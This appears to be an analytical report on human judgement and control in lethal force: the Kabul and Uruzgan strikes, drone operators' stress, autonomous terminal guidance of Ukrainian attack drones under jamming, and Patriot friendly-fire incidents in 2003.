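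Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, later reviewed the strike and found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before launch, at about the time the car arrived, but the operators missed the child. Said told reporters that the child was "100% not obvious" and that a viewer would have had to be looking for one (Stars and Stripes, 2021). A CIA drone was also following the car, and Khan reports that it observed children, possibly in the car, moments before impact. The released pages mention an aircraft outside military control but not the children.

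One witness told military investigators that new intelligence had already indicated the airport attack would be delayed until the next day. According to Khan, the team went ahead with the strike because they were afraid of losing the car. If the witness was right, the Americans had reason to keep watching the car and much less reason to treat it as an immediate danger.

The authority to fire belonged to the commander of the "over-the-horizon strike cell", a team set up to attack targets in places where the United States had no troops. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* places the cell in Qatar, while *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* (Lambert, 2021) reports that its commander was in Kabul, and these can both be true. In either case, the person who decided to fire was not flying the aircraft and relied on other people's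 account of the video.

The missile killed ten people. CIVIC, which campaigns to protect civilians in war, names them as Ahmadi; his sons Zamir (20), Faisal (16) and Farzad (10); his cousin Naser (30); and five younger children, Arwin (7), Benyamin (6), Malika and Somaya (both 3) and Hayat (2).

Analysts saw possible civilian casualties within 20 minutes of the strike. Two to three hours after the strike, they concluded from a frame-by-frame review of the footage that it had killed three children, and an officer told the two top American commanders in Afghanistan. Central Command's statements that day left this out. The next day a Pentagon general told reporters, in a briefing carried by CNN (2021), that large secondary explosions indicated "a substantial amount of explosive material" in the car. McKenzie admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after the Times published its findings.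 By then his investigators thought that a propane tank behind the car had most likely caused the fireball.

### Confirmation bias during a long watch

Said interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part in the strike. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a public summary of his classified report, attributes the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour. Unlike automation bias, it does not require a machine's recommendation, and in Kabul people both chose the car and misread it.

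The analysts' mistake began at the car's first stop. Once they had linked the car to ISIS-K, they read ordinary behaviour as preparation for an attack. Said told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the bag at the first compound worried them because the airport bomber had used a computer bag. He thought the intelligence was probably sound but that the analysts had wrongly tied it to that house and car. The Times later identified the vehicle used to fire rockets at the airport the next day as a white Toyota, so the warning about a white Corolla may have been largely correct.

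A long watch can make such an error worse, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is initially a one in ten chance that a car belongs to an attacker, or odds of 1 to 9. Analysts then see five things, such as a bag changing hands or a gate closing, and judge each to be twice as likely from an attacker as from an ordinary driver. Each sighting doubles the odds, so after five they stand at 32 to 9 and the analysts are 78 per cent sure. If ordinary drivers do all these things just as often as attackers, the odds should have stayed at 1 to 9. Eight hours of ambiguous video could make the team more confident in the same way, even if nothing in it distinguished an attacker from an ordinary driver.

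Watching for longer helps if observers look for evidence that would separate the two explanations. The team could have checked who lived at the first address, or what business occupied the office where the car spent much of the day. McKenzie said it "was not a rushed strike", but also that his forces lacked time to study the target's "pattern of life", the daily routine that analysts normally work out over a longer period. The team followed the car for eight hours, which covered only one working day, so it couldn't know whether Ahmadi made the same trips every day.

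The communications setup made it harder for anyone to object. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the crews operating the aircraft could add context only through a secure chat channel. For urgent, defensive strikes in cities, Said recommended that strike cells share more information with these crews, adopt procedures against confirmation bias and change how they check for civilians. He did not extend this advice to planned strikes, on the grounds that they allow more time to gather intelligence.

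### The convoy in Uruzgan

In Uruzgan the analysts did see children in time. Before dawn on 21 February 2010 an American special forces team and Afghan troops were in the village of Khod when vehicles approached through the mountains. The three vehicles that eventually made up the convoy carried more than 30 civilians, including students, shopkeepers and families on their way to medical appointments. A Predator crew tracked them for three and a half hours. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reconstructs what the crew and the screeners told each other:

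- At 5:34 a.m. the pilot and sensor operator thought they saw a man with a rifle, and the screeners reported a possible weapon. The pilot immediately told the air controller in Khod.
- At 5:36 the screeners reported at least one child near a vehicle. The sensor operator swore and asked where. The pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to identify children than rifles.
- At 5:38 the screeners reported two children. The pilot told the controller that there were "two possible children".
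- At 5:41 the crew saw what looked like a scuffle in the back of a truck. Without asking the screeners, the pilot reported the potential use of human shields.
- At 6:17 the travellers stopped to pray, as many Muslims do at dawn. The sensor operator took this as a sign that they were Taliban.

The ground commander couldn't see the vehicles and depended on these reports. He had asked for helicopters in case a fight began. As the request moved through headquarters, it became a report that troops were already fighting, and the helicopter crews took off believing they were answering an emergency call. The helicopters fired missiles and rockets at the convoy, but the Predator did not fire. The helicopter crews stopped when they spotted brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children. The attack killed up to 23 people and wounded 12.

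Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated the attack for the Army, found that the crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was harmless. One of his investigators counted 19 passages in the transcript where the crew seemed inclined to confirm the target and 13 where they altered the screeners' assessments. The crew's squadron commander replied that the controller in Khod had been eager for a strike before the Predator crew joined in, and that the crew's remarks among themselves hadn't affected what the pilot said over the radio. He had a point about the controller, since the belief that the convoy was hostile started on the ground. But the crew strengthened that belief, and the change from "children" to "possible children" is evidence against his defense of them.

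McHale also blamed two command posts whose staff should have checked that belief. At the special operations headquarters in Kandahar, a captain with three weeks in the job was in charge overnight while three more senior officers slept. He watched the Predator's video from time to time and made no entry in the log for two hours after 5:36. Having more people able to watch the video doesn't help much if none of them considers it their job to question how others interpret it.

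### Discipline and compensation

General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers over Uruzgan, including senior battalion and brigade leaders, and admonished two junior officers, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). A letter of reprimand usually ends an officer's career, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Predator crew belonged to the Air Force, so an Army investigator could criticise them but not recommend discipline. McChrystal asked the Air Force to investigate the crew.

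Nobody received a comparable punishment for the Kabul strike. McKenzie publicly accepted full responsibility. Said found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him describing an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. He left discipline to commanders, who could retrain or dismiss people, and in December 2021 the military decided to hold no one accountable. Human Rights Watch (2021) objected that the Pentagon had kept its full report secret and that press reconstructions gave compelling evidence that the strike team hadn't taken all feasible precautions.

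The difference is partly due to the facts of the two cases. In Uruzgan the screeners warned of children and the crew weakened the warning, whereas Said concluded that the Kabul team had honestly misread ambiguous evidence. But he judged the team by whether its conclusions were reasonable given the information it had. That standard makes it hard to fault anyone when each person's step looks defensible, even if the steps together killed ten civilians. The same difficulty arises in law wherever many people share control of a weapon.

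Compensation also differed. The Army made 23 payments for the people killed in Uruzgan. The Pentagon said in October 2021 that it would pay the Ahmadi family, but Khan found that none of the surviving relatives had received any money by January 2023.

### What distance gave the Americans

Remote control kept the aircrews out of danger. In principle, that should also make them more patient, since a crew in Nevada never has to shoot first to survive. In both attacks, however, the urgency came from danger to other Americans, at the airport in Kabul and in the village of Khod, so taking the pilot out of the aircraft did not reduce the pressure to act quickly.

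The hours of observation had some value. McHale praised the ground commander in Uruzgan for letting the situation develop, but said that inaccurate reporting had wasted the time he gained. The Kabul strike cell was tracking several vehicles that day. Inquiries like these also leave out attacks that someone called off, so they can show that human approval doesn't always prevent a wrongful attack, but not how often it does.

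Figures from the wider air war are no more conclusive. Remotely piloted aircraft released 278 of the 5,102 bombs and missiles that coalition aircraft used in Afghanistan in 2010, or 5.4 per cent. Geographical Imaginations cites a study of military data from 2010 and 2011 in which drone strikes were ten times as likely as strikes by conventional warplanes to kill or injure civilians. The two kinds of aircraft may have attacked different targets in different circumstances, so the gap doesn't prove that distance caused the deaths. But it is hard to argue from these figures that long observation by a remote crew made strikes safer overall.

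Like the screeners in Florida, pilots in the air can see signs that an attack would be wrong and still lack the power to stop it. In September 2009, near Kunduz, American F-15 pilots saw crowds around two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. They were reluctant to bomb and offered to fly over the crowds first to scatter them. A German commander overruled them, and the strike killed 60 civilians by the lowest estimate.

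The clearest benefit was the detailed record these attacks left. Investigators could replay the Kabul video frame by frame, and McHale's team had a 75-page transcript of what the Predator crew and the controller said. The Los Angeles Times obtained most of the transcript through a freedom of information request, and *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) made it public. Few other attacks have left outsiders such detailed evidence of how people decided to use force. But while the military keeps a recording secret, outsiders can't use it to correct a false public statement. The New York Times had to sue for its 66 pages on Kabul, and reporters who interviewed Ahmadi's colleagues were the first to show publicly that he had been carrying water.

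### Stress among the crews

Crews far from the battlefield still watch people die, often in close-up and after observing them for hours. They can develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), with nightmares, flashbacks and constant alertness. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review of the research, cites a large study by Nelson and colleagues in which 8.2 per cent of US Army drone operators developed PTSD within 24 months. The review concludes that PTSD is as common among drone operators as in some combat units, or in some cases more common. It also describes operators' guilt over killing remotely and over the deaths of bystanders.

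A smaller study suggests milder effects. Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress*, gave five questionnaires to 41 Israeli operators, 78 per cent of whom had viewed battlefield scenes. Their average scores for depression and anxiety were significantly below the levels used for diagnosis. A few operators could still have had severe symptoms, though, and a sample of 41 volunteers from one air force can't establish a general rate.

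Those who consider the strain on crews tolerable can point to a comparison with troops who fought on the ground. *Understanding and meeting information needs for patients with posttraumatic stress disorder* cites a RAND estimate that 14 per cent of American veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan had PTSD, well above Nelson's figure of 8.2 per cent for Army drone operators. However, the RAND estimate is the share of veterans who had PTSD at a given time, while Nelson's figure counts new cases over two years. Army operators also often deploy abroad with the units they support, so their rate may not apply to Air Force crews who go home to Las Vegas after a shift.

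The right comparison group for the crews depends on the decision. A commander choosing between an aircraft and a ground patrol should compare crews with soldiers in combat and count the physical injuries that the crews avoid. A doctor planning the crews' care would do better to compare them with the general population. Almost 7 per cent of American adults have PTSD at some point in their lives, which is less than the share of Army operators who developed it in two years.

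## Attack drones that steer themselves when the radio link fails

In Ukraine, both armies constantly jam radio signals, and the small first-person-view (FPV) drones they use by the millions often lose contact with their pilots just before reaching the target. Some of these drones now carry terminal guidance, onboard software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target a person has chosen. The drone can then continue its attack without the radio link, but the pilot may be unable to call it off.

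### How a drone loses its pilot

An FPV pilot depends on two radio links, one to receive the camera picture and one to send commands to the drone. A jammer floods the frequencies with noise until the receiver can't pick out the signal. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers about the problem for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the American think tank CSIS. She reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, and use larger ones to disrupt much wider areas. Ukraine's jammers also frequently interfere with its own drones.

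The jammer gains the advantage as the drone approaches it, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the pilot's transmitter is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 200 metres away, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 2,500 times as strong as the pilot's, assuming nothing blocks either signal. In *Ukranian Drones* (The New York Times Magazine, 2025), C. J. Chivers gives the top speed of small attack drones as 70 miles per hour, or about 31 metres per second. A drone at that speed covers the last 300 metres to its target in under ten seconds, but it needs the most precise steering during that time.

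Terrain can also break the radio link, even without jamming. Over flat ground, a drone 20 kilometres from an antenna 5 metres high drops below the radio horizon when it descends to about 7 metres. Hills, trees and buildings cut the signal earlier in the descent. Crews can sometimes send up a second drone to relay the signal.

Onboard steering can help even where nobody is jamming the radio link, because a working link may still be too slow. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds, during which a drone at top speed travels 60 to 95 metres.

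### The tank strike of November 2025

With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone to within sight of the target, marks an object on the screen and hands control to the software. The software follows that object from one video frame to the next and corrects the drone's course as the object moves or the wind blows. A human is still in the loop because the pilot chose the target, even if nobody is in contact with the drone at the end.

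In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a Reuters report from 29 November (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a pilot from Ukraine's 58th Separate Rifle Brigade, callsign Mex, said he could not have hit a recent target without the drone's guidance system. The target was 20 kilometres away and appeared to be a Russian tank. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons technology expert, describes what is evidently the same strike in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026). McAuliffe writes that the communications link failed and the drone guided itself through the final phase to a target that a human had selected. Reuters explains that such drones can fly on after losing contact but doesn't state outright that this one did. Mex may instead have needed the guidance system because the link was still working, but too poorly for him to aim.

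If the link failed, a person had already judged that the object was a tank, decided to attack it and chosen when to hand over control. The software then steered the drone the rest of the way. Nobody could correct the aim or cancel the attack after that, so if the "tank" was one of the inflatable decoys that both armies put out, the drone would have hit it anyway.

Mex also told Reuters that the software has been trained on vehicles such as cars and motorcycles. If he marks a car from 2 or 3 kilometres away, the software adjusts to the car. This helps when only one vehicle is in view. If an army truck were parked beside an ambulance, however, the adjustment could determine which one the drone hits, and the pilot would still believe he had chosen it.

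Chivers describes another strike in which the link clearly failed. Near Borysivka, a village on the Russian border, a surveillance drone had found signs of a Russian drone team in abandoned warehouses. Jammers had stopped two ordinary FPV drones. A pilot called Lipa then tried with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. His navigator compared the camera picture with a digital map and agreed that they had the right building. Lipa flicked a switch, the drone dived, and the signal disappeared during the descent. The drone hit an outside wall. Another drone filmed the explosion, but the crew couldn't tell whether it had harmed anyone.

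Two people approved that target from their own reading of the evidence. The Bumblebee can reduce the human role in choosing targets, because its software also draws green squares around possible targets, including soldiers on foot, often before the pilot has noticed them. A person still has to designate a target, but automation bias becomes a risk once the software has marked the possibilities.

### How many drones it takes to score a hit

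The average number of drones a unit uses per hit is one divided by the hit rate. If one in five drones hits its target, the unit uses an average of five per hit. The figures for Ukraine convert as follows.

| Type of attack | Success rate | Drones per hit | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV missions | 10–15% | 7–10 | Front-line operators, interviewed by CSIS |
| Missions by highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | Front-line operators, interviewed by CSIS |
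| Drones without autonomous navigation | 10–20% | 5–10 | Soldiers and companies, interviewed by CSIS |
| Drones with autonomous navigation, including terminal guidance | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 | Soldiers and companies, interviewed by CSIS |
| Bumblebee with terminal guidance | Over 70% | Under 1.4 | A sales pamphlet, quoted by Chivers |

None of these figures comes from an independent test. Breaking Defense (2025) reported the CSIS numbers when the study came out in March 2025, and they have circulated widely. Bondar bases the rise to between 70 and 80 per cent on agreement among several interviewees from different military organisations and companies. Some of those companies sell guidance systems, and people in a small industry may agree because they have all heard the same number. The Bumblebee pamphlet is more recent, but it was written to sell the drone.

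The size of the improvement also depends on how often drones hit without autonomous navigation. CSIS says that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, which is right if 20 per cent of ordinary drones hit. If only 10 per cent hit, it makes success at least seven times as likely. Compared with an excellent pilot who hits half the time, it makes success 1.4 to 1.6 times as likely.

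A captain who introduces new technology in Ukraine's Khartiia brigade told Chivers that AI-assisted drones tend to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. He and the CSIS interviewees could both be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a skilled pilot hits 80 per cent of the time when the link holds, but it holds on only half the flights. The pilot's overall hit rate is then 40 per cent. Software that hits 70 per cent of the time, with or without a link, is less accurate than a pilot with a working link but hits much more often overall. In this example, the pilot does better only if the link holds on more than seven flights in eight.

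A hit also may not destroy the target. The guidance systems that CSIS describes usually get the drone to a tank or a trench, but not to a tank's weakest point. In April 2025 a Bumblebee hit an armoured vehicle with protective screens and a jammer, but the vehicle kept moving until a second Bumblebee immobilised it. An army should therefore expect to need more drones per destroyed vehicle than the table shows.

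Even so, a much smaller improvement would justify the expense. One-way attack drones cost as little as $400, according to The Cipher Brief, and one Ukrainian company told CSIS that its guidance equipment adds $50 to $100. A $400 drone with a 15 per cent hit rate costs about $2,700 per hit. Adding $100 of guidance equipment and raising the hit rate to 75 per cent reduces that to about $670. At these prices, the equipment pays for itself if it raises the hit rate from 15 to 19 per cent.

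Drones that can steer themselves are still a minority. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million it contracted for that year. By the end of 2025, one company, NORDA Dynamics, had supplied more than 50,000 guidance units, and another, X-Drone, said it had supplied over 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons. Chivers reports that drones under full human control remained far more numerous and caused most battlefield wounds.

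### Control through a cable

Russia has countered jamming with fibre-optic drones, which keep the pilot in control by replacing the radio link with a cable. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet*, Russian developers began producing these drones while they were still working on machine vision, probably to avoid waiting for that technology to mature. Armies had already used wire-guided weapons for decades.

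A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands as light, so radio noise and hills don't disrupt them. Light takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to travel through 20 kilometres of fibre, so almost all the delay comes from the camera and electronics. The pilot can watch the target until impact and turn the drone away at any point before then.

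The cable adds weight because the drone has to carry the whole reel at launch, and a reel for twice the distance holds twice as much fibre. This weight leaves less capacity for explosives or battery, which limits the range. The fibre can also catch on a branch or power line and snap, and the pilot then loses control just as if a jammer had cut the link. Pilots also have less freedom to circle or double back over cable already laid.

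An optical-fibre cable doesn't reduce the number of pilots or the skill they need, whereas CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use autonomous functions in less than a day. Armies have reasons to use both cables and autonomy. A Ukrainian soldier interviewed for CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* said optical-fibre drones were among the types that had multiplied over the previous year. His own unit was relying on a new drone with AI-enabled targeting.

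### Does jamming make full autonomy unavoidable?

Many people expect the loss of radio links to end human control. They reason that if an enemy can cut every link, only weapons that need no link will work, and any army that insists on human decisions will lose to one that doesn't. McAuliffe worries that such incentives will push human targeting aside completely. In September 2025 Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, warned that his country had less than two years to master AI-powered drones before autonomous weapons made the battlefield "totally ruthless", according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025). Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has said AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027.

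A drone that loses its radio link has to steer itself, but it can steer towards a target a person has already chosen. This requires the pilot to mark the target from beyond the range of the jamming around it. Early NORDA units could take control 400 metres from the target, and by summer 2025 that distance had grown to 2,000 metres. Portable jammers reach 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot has time to choose a target before the drone enters the jammed area, and improvements in terminal guidance make this easier.

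The argument is stronger where jamming covers the whole region around the target, or where the target is hundreds of kilometres away. If the target doesn't move, planners can still choose it before launch. One operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, said he usually receives a 15- to 20-page mission plan with satellite images and details of the air defences. X-Drone's software can recognise a type of target, such as an oil tank, and hit it without a pilot at the controls, but a person has sent the drone to that site to attack that type of target.

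A truck or missile launcher that moves around deep behind the front is harder to attack, because operators can't know before launch where it will be or point it out to the drone afterwards without a link. An army then has to set up a relay, leave the target alone or let the drone choose for itself, as Russia's V2U reportedly does. For these targets, jamming does create pressure to let the drone choose, but it doesn't compel an army to do so.

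The shortage of soldiers probably creates more pressure for full autonomy than jamming does. Each FPV drone normally needs its own pilot, and Chivers reports that more than 20 minutes often pass between launch and attack. NORDA's system allows terminal guidance over at most 2 kilometres, which a drone at top speed covers in about a minute, so the pilot is almost as busy as before. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and Russia hunts its drone crews. Better radios or longer cables would not ease the shortage of pilots. The Cipher Brief describes full drone autonomy as the ultimate objective of Mykhailo Fedorov's plan to remove operators from the battlefield.

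Another objection to the prediction is that the technology isn't good enough. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* calls full autonomy "well out of reach" because of hardware limits and says it is likely to remain so. Bondar herself later said that the technology still fell short of its promise, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*. The captain from Khartiia compared developers' progress to climbing the Empire State Building and said they were still on the first floor.

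These descriptions of drones were fair at the time, but they are a poor basis for a forecast. The distance over which NORDA's software could take control grew fivefold within about a year and a half. A September 2025 Euromaidan Press article said that Ukraine's AI drones couldn't yet hit moving trucks, but a Bumblebee test pilot told Chivers that one had stopped a moving truck that January. Cheap software may well become reliable at finding vehicles, but recognising whether an attack is still justified is harder. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, explains that the software compares camera images with stored examples and steers accordingly, without understanding the situation as an operator does.

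Governments also choose how much human control to require. Ukrainian defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. McAuliffe writes that Russia counts setting a weapon's parameters or being able to switch it off as human control, and doesn't require anyone to check each target. Jamming undermines the Russian rule more, because a pilot can verify a target before the link fails but can't switch the weapon off afterwards.

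### When nobody can call off the attack

An operator can still abort an attack during terminal guidance as long as the radio link works. During a test that Chivers watched, a NORDA pilot locked an unarmed drone onto a moving car and took his hands off the controls. The drone dived to within a short distance of the windscreen before he took over again and steered it away. He then did the same from a greater height. When he turned the drone around, the system briefly identified the van he was sitting in as a possible target. A person could see the mistake at once, but the software had no means of identifying the van as friendly.

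If the link breaks right after the pilot hands over control, the drone flies the whole remaining distance with nobody able to stop it. The figures in the table are for a drone flying at 31 metres per second and a person walking at 1.4 metres per second. A slower drone would take longer to cover the same distance.

| Distance at handover | Time until impact | Distance a person could walk |
|---|---|---|
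| 400 m | 13 seconds | 18 m |
| 1 km | 32 seconds | 45 m |
| 2 km | 64 seconds | 90 m |
| 3 km | 96 seconds | 134 m |

When the drone is 400 metres from its target, there is little time for the scene to change, but from 2 kilometres away, a civilian who was out of the picture when the pilot approved the attack could walk up to the target before the drone arrives. The guidance software keeps following the vehicle or building and is not programmed to look for such a person. At Borysivka, the crew could have seen someone come out of the warehouse by using the surveillance drone, but they could have done nothing about it.

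Losing the link also matters when soldiers try to surrender. A Russian prisoner quoted by CSIS said he had seen only drones, and not one Ukrainian soldier, until he gave himself up. Soldiers in his position have to surrender to a camera. The Russians who held up a cardboard sign outside their dugout near Kharkiv survived because people were watching and could hold back the next robot. A drone that had already locked onto the dugout and lost its link would have struck it despite the sign.

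Pilots who hand over steering early also have to decide whether to attack before they get their best view of the target. An object appears ten times as wide on the screen at 200 metres as at 2 kilometres, so a pilot who steers to the end sees the target most clearly just before impact, when the image may reveal a decoy, a stretcher or a child. A reconnaissance drone closer to the target can provide some of the missing detail, but it can't help with anything that happens after the link fails.

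Like many older weapons, an ordinary artillery shell cannot be recalled after firing, and the gun crew may not be able to see the target at all. A drone that homes in on one marked vehicle may well endanger fewer bystanders than a shell. An army that replaces artillery with such drones may therefore gain precision without giving up any ability to abort. It gives up much of that ability if it uses them to replace teleoperated drones, such as those controlled by fibre-optic cable, whose pilots can change course until the last second.

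Designers could program the drone to turn away or crash harmlessly whenever the link fails. That is acceptable for Trophy, which reportedly shuts down if it loses its operator. With an attack drone, the enemy could again protect a tank by switching on a jammer, which is the problem terminal guidance was meant to solve. More practically, commanders can restrict the handover to military vehicles in open country, require a second person to check the target, and use cable-guided drones where civilians live or where soldiers may be about to surrender. They can also tell pilots to hand over as late as possible, which shortens the time in which nobody can intervene. But a pilot who waits too long will lose the link before handing over and miss the target.

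## Air defence under human supervision: Patriot in 2003 and interceptor drones now

For decades, air defence crews have supervised weapons that can fire without their approval. The American Patriot system, which uses radar-guided missiles to shoot down aircraft and other missiles, entered service in 1984 with an automatic mode. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews fired on all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and almost certainly stopped every one. They also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. An American pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked onto his aircraft.

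### What the crew sees and decides

In 2003, two soldiers in a van ran a Patriot battery's engagements without being able to see the aircraft. MIT Technology Review describes how the radar tracked each object, a computer classified it from features such as its speed, height and angle of descent, and the crew saw the results as icons on a screen. The battery could also send a coded radio signal known as IFF, for "identification friend or foe", which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. No reply can mean an enemy aircraft, a missile or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

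Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the operator receives advice from the computer and must authorise each shot, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains that engineers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is crowded and mistakes are more likely. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence a decision before the system fired. The Army's first instructions therefore told crews not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, which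 arrived too fast for a person to direct each step. The Army came out of the war very confident in automatic operation. In 1992 Hawley warned against relying on it, but nobody acted on his advice.

### The British Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

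The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, heading straight for them. They sent an IFF signal, got no answer and fired in self-defence. The inquiry found that several safeguards had failed together:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. They were so broad that a descending jet met them.
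- The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded it.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and had no data link to show them the wider air picture.
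- The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, with little on false alarms.

Sources disagree about how long the crew had. The British inquiry gives about one minute. FlightGlobal gives less than a minute and adds that the crew were monitoring up to 50 tracks, the computer's records of moving objects. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at under ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three minutes from classification to the aircraft's destruction. Some of the difference may arise because the three minutes include the missile's flight. The crew could have taken a second look or made a short radio call in a minute, but not in ten seconds. The inquiry thought that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because its path was changing and the computer would have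 reclassified it.

Sources also disagree on whether the human was in or on the loop. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, writes that the battery was in semi-automatic mode and that the operator approved the shot. According to the British summary, too, the crew launched the missile. Hawley, however, attributes both shoot-downs to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. If Scharre is right, a human in the loop accepted a wrong classification of the Tornado, and a rule requiring human approval would not have prevented the shoot-down.

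US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules they had been given. It found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F-16 that fired first

The next day a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported that the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile system.

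Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth as writing that Patriot radars locked onto more than a few allied aircrews. Those crews had to manoeuvre hard, release chaff to confuse the radar and call urgently for someone to make the battery break its lock. A pilot can't tell whether the people behind a radar lock intend to fire, so supervising a weapon properly includes controlling its radar.

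StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reported that this battery's crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic, leaving nobody to supervise them. That claim is unconfirmed. If it is true, the battery went from human supervision to full autonomy because two people left a van, without anyone changing a setting.

### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted crews to take a second look before firing. Some units put their launchers on standby, so the computer could stay in automatic mode but couldn't launch. On 2 April a Patriot missile nevertheless killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying his F/A-18 back to its aircraft carrier from central Iraq.

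There are two accounts of what happened. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) gives Central Command's. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery reached the same conclusion. The reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches.

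According to Hawley's 2017 account, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, when there was no missile and not yet an aircraft. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile switched on its seeker, searched for the nonexistent target and found the F/A-18.

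The accounts differ on whether the officer meant to fire and on what the radar saw. In 2007 Hawley wrote that Patriot had misclassified the jet, which is closer to Central Command's version. His later account better explains why the crews didn't see an aircraft's speed and path on their screens, which Central Command's summary leaves open. It also shows that standby could be a misleading safeguard, because it stopped the launchers from firing but meant that an order to get ready had the effect of an order to shoot.

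In Central Command's version, much of the harm came from the agreement between the batteries. Two reports are strong evidence only if they can be wrong for different reasons. Batteries that use the same kind of radar and the same software may make the same mistake, in which case the second report raises confidence but adds little information.

The operators could have aborted the missile after launch. An Army board thought the evidence available at the time was good enough to justify doing so and recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley considered this unfair and clearly based on hindsight. Central Command's spokeswoman said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

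### Rare mistakes among 41,000 flights

American Patriot units hit an ally two of the 11 times they fired, or 18 per cent. Even a low error rate could produce that share, because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Iraq fired nine missiles at the defended areas, according to the Defense Science Board. A system that wrongly fired on one sortie in 20,000 would hit about two aircraft in 41,000 sorties. If it also fired correctly at nine missiles, two of its 11 shots would be wrong. Measured per sortie, the Patriot system was right more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

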